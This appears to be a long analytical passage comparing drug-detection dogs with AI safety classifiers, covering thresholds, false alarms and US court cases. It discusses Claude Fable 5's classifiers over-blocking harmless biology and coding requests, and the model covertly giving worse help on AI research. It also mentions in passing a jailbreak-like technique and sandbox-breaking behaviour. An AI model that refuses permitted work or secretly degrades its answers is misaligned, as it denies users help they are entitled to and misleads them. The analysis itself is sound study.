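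Having the dog sniff other cars helps much less if the handler knows which car is the suspect's. Ensminger and Papet describe a Michigan case in which a handler led her dog around a test car at an airport, where it did not alert, and then around the suspect's car, where it did. The court thought this reduced the chance of cueing. The test showed that the dog would not alert on every car, but the handler could still have cued it at the suspect's car because she knew which one it was.

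At a roadside stop there is usually only one car, and the handler may be the officer who stopped it. Video is then the best available check on the alert. In *Canine detection of chronic wasting disease (CWD) in laboratory and field settings*, a study of dogs trained to detect a deer disease by smell, two experimenters independently reviewed the videos and recorded the dog's trained response separately from the handler's call. Police could do the same, with reviewers who do not know whether the search found drugs.

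Such a review can work only if someone other than the handler can see the alert. Ensminger and Papet describe a Nebraska trooper who said his dog had alerted by sniffing more intensely, although it had not scratched, which was the alert it was trained to give. He conceded that perhaps only someone familiar with the dog would notice. Reviewers should also look for possible cues from the handler, such as a tightened leash, a tap on the car or a sudden stop beside the boot.

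Training can make cueing less likely. *Insights from the field* (Sucher, Medrano and colleagues, 2026) supports single-blind and double-blind exercises because expectations can bias how handlers interpret their dogs. Regular blank searches are equally important because both handlers and dogs need practice with searches where there is nothing to find.

In AI screening, the operator can hide the first classifier's score from human reviewers and mix some unflagged cases into their queue. A second classifier should use different information or training data where possible, because being larger or having a different name does not make its errors independent of the first classifier's.

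The operator should then measure the second classifier's error rates on cases that the first one flagged. Suppose the second classifier flags 5% of all harmless messages. If it also flags about 50 of 1,000 harmless messages that the first one flagged, the two classifiers' false alarms are close to independent. If it flags 450 of those 1,000, the calculation should use a false-alarm rate of 45%. The operator also needs a separate sample of real attacks that the first classifier caught, because the second one's sensitivity may differ on those too.

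## Setting the threshold and choosing the response

Whether an operator should act on an alert depends on how likely it is to be right and how much harm each kind of error would do. A 1% chance that a suitcase holds a bomb is a good reason to open it, but the same chance that a traveller is carrying cannabis is a poor reason for a strip search.

### The decision rule

Let *p* be the chance that a case contains the target. If the operator acts, the only possible error is a false alarm, which has a chance of 1 − *p*. If the operator does nothing, the only possible error is a miss, which has a chance of *p*. Acting has the lower expected cost when:

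p × cost of a miss > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

Rearranging gives the lowest chance at which the operator should act:

p > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

In odds, the right-hand side is simply the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. Putting these odds into the earlier formula for the minimum likelihood ratio, with a base rate of π, gives:

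likelihood ratio > [(1 − π) ÷ π] × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the part in square brackets is 9,999.

| Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Lowest chance that justifies acting | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 50% | 9,999 |
| 100 times as much | 1% | 100 |
| 10,000 times as much | 0.01% | 1 |
| 1,000,000 times as much | 0.0001% | 0.01 |

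If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the operator should act only if the evidence favours the target by about 100 to 1. If a miss is a million times as bad, the operator should act even without a hint of the target, unless the evidence favours a harmless explanation by more than 100 to 1.

The likelihood ratio in this rule describes a single case, for example how much more common a score of exactly 0.83 is among bad requests than among harmless ones. The ratio for alerts in general is higher because it also covers cases that scored well above the threshold. For a dog that either sits or doesn't, the two ratios are the same.

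The harm counted for a miss should include only what the response would have prevented. If half of the people refused by one AI system get the same help from another, refusing prevents half as much harm, so the evidence needed to justify it has to be twice as strong. False alarms tend to harm innocent users, while the public bears most of the harm from misses, so an operator that counts only its own losses may choose a threshold that is wrong for everyone else.

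### The price of a stricter threshold

Suppose a detector with a d′ of 2.93, like the earlier drug dog, screens a million requests, 100 of them bad. The table assumes the bell curves described earlier. Its last column counts each false alarm as one unit of harm and each miss as 100.

| False-alarm rate | Bad requests caught | False alarms | PPV | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90 | 50,000 | 0.18% | 51,000 |
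| 1% | 73 | 10,000 | 0.72% | 12,700 |
| 0.12% | 46 | 1,200 | 3.7% | 6,600 |
| 0.01% | 21 | 100 | 18% | 8,000 |
| No screen | 0 | 0 | – | 10,000 |

At a false-alarm rate of 5% or 1%, the screen does more harm than having no screen. Total harm is lowest at a rate of 0.12%, where a request exactly at the threshold has a likelihood ratio of 100, as the rule requires. About 96% of the alerts at this setting are wrong. The strictest setting has a much higher PPV, but it misses 79 of the 100 bad requests and does more harm overall, so an operator who aimed only for the highest PPV would choose badly.

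Each further loosening of the threshold also adds more false alarms per extra bad request caught. Going from 21 to 46 bad requests caught adds about 45 false alarms for each extra catch. Going from 46 to 73 adds about 330, and going from 73 to 90 adds about 2,300. If a miss were a million times as bad as a false alarm, even that last step would be worth taking, and the best threshold would catch 99.9% of the bad requests and flag 54% of the harmless ones.

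All these settings lie on one ROC curve, so changing the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. Reducing both requires a detector that better separates bad requests from the rest. With a d′ of 5 instead of 2.93, it would catch 90 of the 100 bad requests at a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, and 47% of its alerts would be right. The total cost would fall to about 1,100.

### The safety margin of Claude Fable 5

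Anthropic deliberately set a very low threshold for the classifiers that check requests to its model Claude Fable 5. The model launched on 9 June 2026 together with Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards for a small group of approved users. Fable's classifiers look for requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. When a classifier fires, a less capable model, which at launch was Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic calls this a fallback.

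Anthropic's earlier classifiers blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic said it diverted most biology and chemistry requests this time because well-resourced attackers might seek help with risky research and because the new models were better at real scientific work. In one test, the new models outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's shell. Gene therapy researchers need this skill, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

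Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains the low threshold as a "safety margin". Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. For Fable 5, Anthropic made this margin much larger than in any earlier launch.

The decision rule supports a margin like this if a miss does enough harm. Anthropic has not put a number on the harm from a miss or a diversion, but its choice implies a minimum for how much worse a miss is. If one biology request in a million were a real attempt to make a weapon, diverting every biology request would be worthwhile only if a miss did at least a million times as much harm as a diversion. That is plausible for a biological attack that kills many people, provided the diversion would prevent it.

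The margin also protects against jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get past the safeguards. Suppose a jailbreak lowers the score of every bad request by one standard deviation. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the detector in the table would then catch 61% of bad requests instead of 90%. Lowering the threshold by the same amount would bring the catch rate back to 90% but raise the false-alarm rate to 26%.

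Something similar happened to Fable within weeks. Amazon researchers found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities, and the US government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to suspend access from 12 June to 1 July. Anthropic found that much weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, but it still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. It acknowledged that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

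How much harm the false alarms did depends on what Anthropic could have done instead. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. If that delay was the alternative, a biologist diverted to Opus lost little, because nobody would have had Fable in the meantime. But if Anthropic could have launched with narrower safeguards, the biologist lost access to the better model. Anthropic's argument is strongest if a more precise classifier could not have been ready in June.

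### Complaints and averages

Users soon found that the classifiers diverted some harmless questions. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that they diverted "What is protein?" in launch week, though the question got through a day or so later. Fortune (2026) quotes Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, calling the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, writes that the over-blocking became a running joke and that some users had sessions stop in the middle of a task.

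These complaints are compatible with Anthropic's statement that the safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. Suppose 4% of sessions concern biology, and the classifiers fire in 95% of those and 1% of the rest. They would then fire in 4.8% of all sessions. Any group that accounts for less than 5% of sessions could lose access to the model in every session without raising the average above 5%.

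The independent testing company Vals AI found this pattern when it scored the model in two ways, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch. One method let Opus answer the diverted questions, and the other counted every refusal as a failure. Counting refusals as failures lowered the overall score only from 75.1% to 74.9%, but it lowered the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93% to 56%. Vals AI also reported that Fable refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

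*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small test by an unnamed author, used 120 multiple-choice questions from a standard academic test, 15 in each of eight subjects. Opus 4.8 answered all of them.

| Subject | Questions that Fable's classifiers blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
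| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. The reported overall false-positive rate of 36% depends on the choice of subjects and would have been zero for mathematics alone. The test is good evidence that the classifiers blocked most school biology at the time, but weak evidence that they blocked it more often than virology, because a gap of 15 to 11 could easily arise by chance. The classifiers blocked no computer security questions, which seems to contradict Vals AI, but the questions here tested knowledge, and the classifiers may respond mainly to requests for practical work such as breaking into a system.

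People also disagree about what counts as a false alarm. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. "Dual use" means that a task can help both attackers and defenders. Fable's classifiers are supposed to block the first two categories, so when they block a professional who is testing a client's network with permission, the alert is correct by Anthropic's definition, but the professional would call it a false alarm. The same applies to a virologist working on a vaccine.

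### Later revisions

Anthropic has since reduced the number of blocks several times.

| Date in 2026 | Change that Anthropic reported |
|---|---|
| 7 August | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks on Fable 5 |
| September, Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code, its coding tool |
| November, Fable 5.2 | About 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1: about 60% fewer for cybersecurity and 40% fewer for biology |

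For the August revision, Anthropic rewrote the rules that separate allowed from blocked content, asked experts to comment on them, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology should now mostly get through. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a less capable model, which by then was Opus 5.

The August announcement applies the 85% cut to all biology-related fallbacks, but Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* applies it to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Suppose that out of 1,000 fallbacks, 700 were elementary questions and 300 were research. Cutting only the elementary ones by 85% would leave 405 fallbacks, an overall fall of about 60%.

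Neither version shows how many fallbacks are justified. The classifier diverted almost everything at launch, so it can hardly catch more real attempts now. If it still catches as many with 15% of the fallbacks, the PPV is 6.7 times as high. If one in 10,000 diverted requests was a real attempt at launch, about one in 1,500 would be now, and nearly all fallbacks would still be false alarms.

The classifier may also miss more attempts than before. At one setting, the detector with a d′ of 2.93 flags 54% of harmless requests. Raising the threshold until it flags 8% would reduce these alerts by 85% without improving the detector, and the share of bad requests it misses would rise about 50-fold, from about 0.1% to 6%. Anthropic attributes its own reduction to a classifier that better distinguishes harmless from dual-use questions. It checked that the new version "would still generally trigger"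 on harmful and dual-use research content, but gave no miss rate for either version. It has not included the biology classifier's PPV in any of its announcements.

The evidence on misses is better for cybersecurity. At launch, Anthropic reported that outside testers had spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short test. Like the earlier tests of Constitutional Classifiers, these tests did not measure a miss rate.

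Part of the September reduction came from a change in what Anthropic blocks. Fable 5.1 is now allowed to look for software vulnerabilities, though not to write programs that exploit them. Permitting something that used to be blocked reduces a classifier's alerts even if the classifier distinguishes attackers from defenders no better than before. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model says the company chose a wider safety margin because the model is better at hacking, and that the safeguards still produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch. Fable 5.1's safeguards remain more likely to trigger than those of the less capable Opus 5.

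Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as before (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). If that is right, the detector has improved, not just become less cautious. The 55% figure comes from early testing in three Anthropic products, and Fable still blocks most biology research. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) directs organisations in biomedical research and cybersecurity to apply for Mythos instead. Vetting applicants gives the company evidence it cannot get from the wording of a request.

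### Graded responses

An operator can respond to an alert in several ways, and a harsher response needs stronger evidence. Each response should be compared with the next gentler one rather than with doing nothing. If diverting a request already prevents most of the harm, banning the user has to be justified by the remaining harm it would prevent.

The table shows how this works with invented values. For the AI screen, one unit is the harm of diverting one innocent user, and a successful misuse does 10,000 units of harm. For the dog, one unit is the harm of questioning one innocent traveller, and drugs that get through do 50 units of harm.

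| Response | Cost to an innocent person | Share of the harm prevented | Lowest chance that justifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI flag:** log the request | 0.001 | 10% | 0.0001% |
| Run a second check and divert if it agrees | 0.1 | 70% | 0.002% |
| Divert at once to a weaker model | 1 | 80% | 0.09% |
| Refuse | 3 | 85% | 0.4% |
| Ban the account | 500 | 95% | 33% |
| Report the user to the police | 5,000 | 99% | 92% |
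| **Dog alert:** ask questions | 1 | 20% | 9% |
| Pat the person down | 5 | 70% | 14% |
| Strip search | 100 | 95% | 88% |

For example, refusing instead of diverting does two more units of harm to an innocent user and prevents another 5% of the harm from misuse, or 500 units. Refusing is therefore justified only if the odds of misuse are at least 2 to 500, a chance of about 0.4%.

At a base rate of 1 in 10,000 and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the earlier detector has a PPV of 0.18%. By these values, that PPV is high enough to justify diverting a request but not refusing it. Even at the strictest setting, where the PPV is 18%, an alert would not justify a ban without support from a second check or other evidence.

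If each find is valued at 50 units, the New South Wales dogs' find rate of 26% would justify questions and a pat-down, but not a strip search. Someone who valued each find at 2,000 units would accept a strip search at a 16% chance of a find. People who agree on how accurate the dogs are can therefore still disagree about using them.

Under the rule, very high stakes can justify harsh treatment of many innocent people. If misuse did a million units of harm instead of 10,000, a 0.5% chance that a user is an attacker would justify a ban. At that probability, about 200 innocent users would be banned for each attacker. Anyone who objects to that in principle needs a limit on harsh responses that does not depend on the total harm.

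The choice of response also changes how much harm a false alarm does. In Vals AI's test, the classifiers flagged the same science questions under both scoring methods. With Opus answering them, the score was 93%, so diversion hurt the user very little on these questions. Refusal would have lowered the score by about 38 percentage points. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, diversion is the default in the company's own apps, but programmers who use the model through its developer interface have to set it up themselves. If they don't, they get no answer to a flagged question.

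Diversion still reduces performance on harder tasks. In Anthropic's own comparison on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of agentic coding, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% with its safeguards on, and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. The two share the same underlying model, so the safeguards probably account for most of the gap.

A hidden response can be more precise but harder to defend. At launch, Fable also gave worse help with developing advanced language models, without telling the user. Anthropic abandoned this within days of a public outcry. Its statement, quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, explained that visible safeguards must be robust because users can probe them, while invisible ones can be narrower and have very few false positives. But a user who receives a worse answer without knowing it cannot complain, try another model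 or discount the result. Each false alarm may therefore do more harm, even if there are fewer.

Penalties that build up over several alerts need particular care. Suppose an operator bans anyone with three flags, and each harmless request has a 5% chance of a flag. If the errors are independent, an innocent user who sends 100 requests has an 88% chance of a ban. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the chance falls to about one in 6,700. But the errors usually aren't independent, because users often return to the same subject, as a biologist does with biology. An operator should therefore count several flags on the same subject as little more than one.

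### Reviewers' workload

Reviewing alerts by hand can cost more than running the detector. If the million requests in the earlier example arrive in one day and the false-alarm rate is 5%, the detector raises about 50,000 alerts. Reading them at two minutes each takes about 1,670 hours, or a working day for about 210 people, and only about one alert in 560 is right. At a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, the detector raises about 120 alerts, which one person can read in about four hours.

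When there are too many alerts to read, reviewers catch more bad requests by starting with the highest scores. Suppose they can handle 1,000 alerts a day. If they pick 1,000 of the 50,000 alerts at random, they will see about two of the 100 bad requests, compared with about 43 if they take the 1,000 with the highest scores. A dog's yes-or-no alerts cannot be ranked like this unless the handler also records how strong each one was.

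Reviewers also become less attentive when most alerts are false, like the baggage screeners described earlier. If the detector catches 90% of bad requests but reviewers overlook 40% of those, the system as a whole catches only 54%. The operator can measure how many reviewers miss by adding known bad requests to the queue and counting how many they recognise. Telling reviewers the results may help them stay alert, though it would probably also lead to more false alarms, as with the baggage screeners.

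An automatic response avoids this work, so a company can divert thousands of harmless requests for every bad one. But it leaves users to reword a question or start again. Anthropic advises users who want to switch back to Fable to edit the earlier message before retrying. Attackers also reword blocked requests until one gets through. When a screen raises many false alarms, more innocent users do the same, so repeated attempts become weaker evidence of bad intent.

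### Deterrence

Supporters of screening sometimes argue that it prevents offences even if most of its alerts are wrong. They could be right, because someone deciding whether to carry drugs cares about the chance of getting caught, which depends on sensitivity, not PPV. The drug dog in the first section alerts on 90% of carriers. If the police search everyone it alerts on, carriers face a high risk of getting caught, even though 85% of those searches find nothing.

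Random searches can deter people too. That dog alerts on 5.85% of travellers. If police searched the same share at random, each carrier would have a 5.85% chance of being searched, compared with 90% with the dog. The dog's contribution is the difference between those two chances, so evidence that searches deter people doesn't show that the dog works. An inaccurate dog might also deter carriers who believe it is accurate, but that effect would probably fade as they learned otherwise.

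Successful deterrence also lowers the PPV. If the dog's presence cuts the share of travellers carrying drugs from 1% to 0.5%, the share of its alerts that are right falls from 15% to 8%. A falling find rate could therefore mean that the screening is working, that the dog has become less accurate, or that carriers have moved to another station.

To tell these apart, an agency needs a measure that does not come from the alerts. It could bring in dogs at randomly chosen stations and compare drug use or drug-related injuries. The comparison should cover the whole area, because carriers may avoid the stations with dogs. It should also include harm caused by the screening itself, for example if people swallow all their drugs at once when they see a dog.

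An AI screen deters misuse only if attackers cannot easily go elsewhere or keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of getting through, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Raising the price of each attempt can help. To disrupt coordinated attacks, Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before the model answers, including those about biology. Innocent users whose questions trigger the classifier pay the same charge. Anthropic says it charges in the categories with its lowest false-positive rates, but gives no figures.

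## Deciding whether an alert justifies a search or a sanction

An alert can be a reason to look further, a reason to punish someone, or part of the proof of guilt at a trial. A search after a false alert harms the person searched, but it also shows that nothing was there. A fine or an account ban based on the alert alone has no such check, so if 73% of the alerts are false, 73% of these penalties fall on innocent people.

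Courts set different standards for searches and sanctions. To search a car without consent, US police usually need probable cause, which the Supreme Court describes as a "fair probability" of finding contraband or evidence of a crime. Civil courts normally ask whether a claim is more likely true than not. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt.

Only the civil standard translates directly into a number, just over 50%. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the decision rule from the previous section sets the minimum probability of guilt for a conviction at 10 ÷ 11, or 91%. The table's 30% threshold for a search is an assumption, because the Supreme Court refuses to give a figure.

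| Use of the alert | Chance of being right | Likelihood ratio needed at a 1% base rate | Likelihood ratio needed at a 10% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search a car | 30% | 42 | 3.9 |
| Impose a civil penalty | 50% | 99 | 9 |
| Convict | 91% | 990 | 90 |

The drug dog in the running example has a ratio of 18, which is too low for any of these uses at a base rate of 1%. At 10%, its alert would support a search or a civil penalty but not a conviction. Prosecutors rarely need the alert as proof, because a successful search gives them a substance that a laboratory can identify.

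### When a sniff is not a search

US law treats a dog's sniff and the search that follows it separately. In *United States v. Place* (1983), drug agents had a dog sniff an airline passenger's luggage. The Constitution's Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches, but the Supreme Court held that the sniff was not a search because it "discloses only the presence or absence of narcotics, a contraband item". Nobody has a legitimate privacy interest in possessing illegal drugs, so police can have a dog sniff a bag in public without first suspecting its owner.

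In *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005), the Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to a car that police had stopped for speeding. Justice David Souter dissented, calling the infallible dog "a creature of legal fiction". He cited a study in which dogs in artificial tests gave false positives between 12.5% and 60% of the time, depending on the length of the search. Goldberg's *Getting Beyond Intuition in the Probable Cause Inquiry* also discusses the study. The range does not apply directly to a quick walk around a car, because a longer search gives a dog more chances to be wrong.

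Souter's argument depends only on dogs making mistakes. After a false alert, officers open an innocent person's bag and see anything private inside, so he wanted courts to treat the sniff as a search. The majority answered that the driver, Roy Caballes, had offered no evidence that dogs alert to anything except contraband and had not argued that a false alert by itself reveals anything private.

Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg warned in a separate dissent that police could now bring in a dog at any traffic stop. Doing so would also lower the base rate, so a larger share of alerts would be false.

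### Aldo's record

*Florida v. Harris* (2013) concerned the search that follows an alert. According to the opinion, published by FindLaw, Officer William Wheetley stopped Clayton Harris's truck in June 2006 because its licence plate had expired. Harris was shaking and breathing rapidly, had an open can of beer, and refused to consent to a search. Wheetley then led his dog, Aldo, around the truck. Aldo, who was trained to detect methamphetamine, marijuana, cocaine, heroin and ecstasy, alerted at the driver's door handle.

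Wheetley found none of those drugs, but he did find 200 pseudoephedrine pills, 8,000 matches and other ingredients for making methamphetamine. Harris admitted that he regularly made the drug at home. While Harris was out on bail, Wheetley stopped him again for a broken brake light. Aldo alerted at the same door handle, but this time Wheetley searched and found nothing of interest.

Whether Aldo was right depends on what counts as the target. If it is one of the five drugs, both alerts were false. If it is evidence of a drug crime, which is enough for probable cause, the first alert was right and the second was wrong. If it is the odour of a drug, both may have been right, because Harris could have left traces of methamphetamine on the handle.

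Aldo had completed a 120-hour course with a different handler, and his one-year certificate had expired the year before the first stop. He and Wheetley had since taken a 40-hour refresher course, and they trained for four hours a week in vehicles and buildings, some of which held no drugs. According to the training logs, Aldo always found the hidden drugs and earned "satisfactory", the higher of two grades, on every day of training. This is evidence of high sensitivity, but the grades don't show how many false alerts he gave.

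Wheetley kept field records only of alerts that led to arrests. Such records would make even a dog that alerts at random look successful.

The Florida Supreme Court ruled that a dog's training and certification alone could not establish probable cause. The state also had to produce the dog's field records, including alerts after which officers found nothing, along with evidence about the training, the certificate and the handler. The judges thought such records could show whether a handler was cueing the dog or the dog was responding to old odours. Under the ruling, an officer without these records could never rely on an alert as probable cause.

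The US Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that probable cause depends on all the circumstances, not on a fixed checklist. She also wondered how a dog new to the job could ever meet Florida's test. She considered controlled tests better evidence than field records because the testers know where the drugs are.

Under *Harris*, a court can presume that an alert gives probable cause if a genuine organisation has certified the dog after a controlled test, or if the dog has recently completed a training programme that tested its ability to find drugs. A defendant can rebut the presumption by questioning the handler, calling experts, criticising the test, or showing that something went wrong with the particular alert. Harris's lawyer had not challenged Aldo's training at the original hearing, and the Court refused to consider objections to it later.

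### The Court's case against field records

Kagan correctly pointed out that field records leave out most misses, because officers do not search a car when the dog does not alert to it. But misses do not change the share of alerts that are right, which is what a driver whose car has just drawn an alert needs to know.

She also noted that an alert without a find may not be a mistake, since the drugs may be too well hidden or only their odour may remain. Field records are therefore a poor measure of how well a dog detects odour. But the legal question is what a search is likely to find. Goldberg argues that an alert to the odour of cocaine that is no longer in the car does not justify a search, and that courts should count every alert without a find as wrong. This rule understates how often drugs are present, because officers overlook some, but it correctly measures how often searches find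 them.

Kagan refused to judge an alert by the result of the search that followed. She is right about a single search, which can be justified and still find nothing. But a record of 100 earlier alerts is available before the next search and helps predict its result. Aldo's two alerts on Harris's truck were too few to serve as such a record, and both could have come from the same residue.

She also argued that police departments want accurate dogs because false alerts waste time and create needless risk. But a dog that alerts too readily still gives its handler the legal authority to search, and the search may find something else. Harris, for example, faced charges over chemicals that Aldo was not trained to detect.

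### From a certificate to a roadside alert

Controlled tests don't account for the base rate, which here is the share of cars at the roadside that contain drugs. Goldberg imagines a dog that never misses cocaine and alerts on only two in every 1,000 clean cars. If one car in 10,000 contains cocaine, only about 5% of the dog's alerts will be right, and Goldberg doubts that such an alert could be probable cause.

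The table compares Bandit with a dog that barely meets SWGDOG's pass mark by finding 90% of targets and alerting on 10% of clean items. The comparison is based on the assumption that these rates also apply to whole cars.

| Share of sniffed cars with drugs | Alerts that are right, barely certified dog | Alerts that are right, Bandit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.09% | 4.8% |
| 1% | 8.3% | 83% |
| 5% | 32% | 96% |
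| 10% | 50% | 98% |
| 25% | 75% | 99% |

Both dogs would hold the same certificate. At a base rate of 1%, five in six of the first dog's alerts are correct, compared with one in twelve of the second's, yet the presumption in *Harris* applies equally to both unless the defendant challenges it.

A defender of *Harris* can reply that officers usually call a dog because something has already made them suspicious, as Harris's behaviour did. Probable cause also does not require a probability above 50%. If 30% were enough, an alert from the barely certified dog would meet that threshold as long as about one in 22 sniffed cars contained drugs, and an officer with some skill at spotting smugglers could easily pick cars with drugs more often than that.

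A dog's certificate is good support for a search when officers already had reason to suspect the driver, provided that the dog did not simply pick up the officer's suspicion. It is much weaker support at a roadblock or a routine traffic stop. The certificate is the same in both situations, so a court cannot use it to tell them apart. The court also needs to know how often cars chosen in the same way turn out to contain drugs.

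The department could also use such a figure to answer Kagan's question about a new dog. It could estimate the base rate from its other dogs' searches and combine it with the new dog's test results.

### How courts have read success rates

Before *Harris*, many US courts looked at field records but reached inconsistent results. Goldberg collects these examples. The success rate is roughly the share of alerts that led to drugs.

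| Case | Success rate before the court | Was the alert enough? |
|---|---|---|
| *United States v. Kennedy* (1997) | 70–80% | Yes |
| *United States v. Scarborough* (1997) | 92% | Yes |
| *United States v. Huerta* (2002) | About 65% | Not by itself |
| *United States v. Donnelly* (2007) | About 50% | The court found probable cause |
| *Commonwealth v. Ramos* (2008) | 5 or 6 correct alerts, 2 false | No |
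| *United States v. Anderson* (2010) | 55% | Yes |

Courts accepted a dog whose alerts were correct 55% of the time but not dogs with rates of about 65% and 75%. The small record in *Ramos* may partly justify the difference, because six correct alerts out of eight are compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from about 35% to 97%.

Goldberg also found a case in which the courts used the wrong denominator. In *United States v. Smith*, the prosecution relied on a dog called Dusty, which police had used 89 times over two years. Dusty alerted 57 times, and officers found no drugs after 25 of those alerts. An investigator testified that there were no drugs almost 30% of the times Dusty alerted, and the appeals court later discussed an "alleged 70% accuracy rate".

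The investigator's figure comes from dividing by every sniff instead of every alert:

25 ÷ 89 = 28%

25 ÷ 57 = 44%

So Dusty's find rate was 56%, not 70%. His alert may also have added little. Officers found drugs in 32 of the 89 places he sniffed, so at least 36% of them contained drugs regardless of whether he alerted. He alerted on 25 of the 57 places where they found none, so even if he missed nothing, the likelihood ratio was about 2.3. If some of those 25 places held drugs that the officers overlooked, Dusty was better than this suggests. Otherwise, most of his success came from the officers' choice of where to use him.

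A 56% find rate might still satisfy probable cause. But if officers took Dusty to places they had less reason to suspect, his earlier record would no longer apply.

### Legal cannabis and the change of target

In *Place*, the Supreme Court assumed that everything a drug dog detects is illegal. In 2018, Congress legalised hemp, which is cannabis with no more than 0.3% delta-9 THC, the main intoxicating compound. Hemp and marijuana smell the same, and only a laboratory can tell them apart. Even a laboratory test cannot show whether someone's medical cannabis is legal, because the same product may be legal for a registered patient and illegal for another driver.

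Legalising hemp did not change the odour that a cannabis dog is trained to detect, so an alert to hemp is still correct by the trainer's definition. For an officer looking for contraband, it is now a false alarm. The table assumes that 100 of 1,000 cars contain illegal drugs. It also assumes that the dog alerts on 90% of those 100 cars, 90% of cars with only legal cannabis, and 5% of the rest.

| Cars with only legal cannabis | Alerts to illegal drugs | Alerts to legal cannabis | Other false alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
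|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 0 | 45 | 67% |
| 50 | 90 | 45 | 43 | 51% |
| 100 | 90 | 90 | 40 | 41% |
| 200 | 90 | 180 | 35 | 30% |

The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered this problem in *United States v. Saine*, decided on 22 December 2025 and reprinted in the Milton and Charlotte Kramer Law Clinic's *Appendix* (2026). In August 2021, police in Kingsport, Tennessee, approached Ricco Saine beside his truck in a motel car park. An official notice named him as a suspected drug dealer, and the officer knew the motel for drug crime. A dog that could not distinguish hemp from marijuana alerted on the truck. Officers found a pistol and a small amount of what looked like marijuana, though nobody established what it was. Saine had a felony conviction, so he could not legally possess the gun.

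The court upheld the search, reasoning that probable cause is a matter of probability and does not require officers to rule out every innocent explanation. The judges accepted that hemp might one day be so common that an alert no longer indicates a fair probability of contraband, but they saw no proof of that in the "sparse record".

In the table, that day comes when about 5% of cars carry only legal cannabis if probable cause requires 50%, and at about 19% if it requires 30%. The court did not set a threshold or estimate how common hemp is. It also relied on the notice about Saine and the motel's reputation, so it did not decide whether the same alert would be enough for a driver police knew nothing about.

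Saine has asked the US Supreme Court to hear the case. In *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, his lawyer, Pollis (2026), argues that a dog trained on cannabis no longer detects only contraband, so the sniff should count as a search. The Sixth Circuit addressed probable cause without ruling on that point. SMU's *Petitions and applications docketed on April 30, 2026* (2026) lists the petition as No. 25-1239. The Sixth Circuit's ruling binds federal courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee unless the Supreme Court overturns it.

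Pollis's strongest objection is to the burden of proof that the Sixth Circuit's approach puts on defendants. A defendant who shows that the dog responds to hemp must also show that hemp is common enough to matter. Few defendants could pay for a survey of what drivers carry, and the police hold the records of past searches. Pollis would have courts drop the *Harris* presumption for dogs trained on cannabis and make the government prove probable cause in the ordinary way.

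Other parts of the petition are less convincing. Pollis says *Harris* assumed that a reliable dog alerts only to contraband, but the opinion expressly accepts alerts to the odour of drugs that are no longer there. Hemp is still a harder case for the police than residual odour, because its smell is not evidence of any crime. The petition also cites a survey in which 10.5% of Americans had used cannabidiol, a hemp product, in the past 30 days. That figure doesn't show how many cars contain hemp that a dog can smell, since many users will have left the product at home.

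The share of cannabis that is legal may keep changing. In November 2025, Congress passed a narrower definition of hemp that counts all forms of THC and excludes some intoxicating products. It takes effect on 12 November 2026 and could make a larger share of alerts correct even if the dogs perform no differently. Some police forces have instead replaced their cannabis dogs or, where possible, retrained them.

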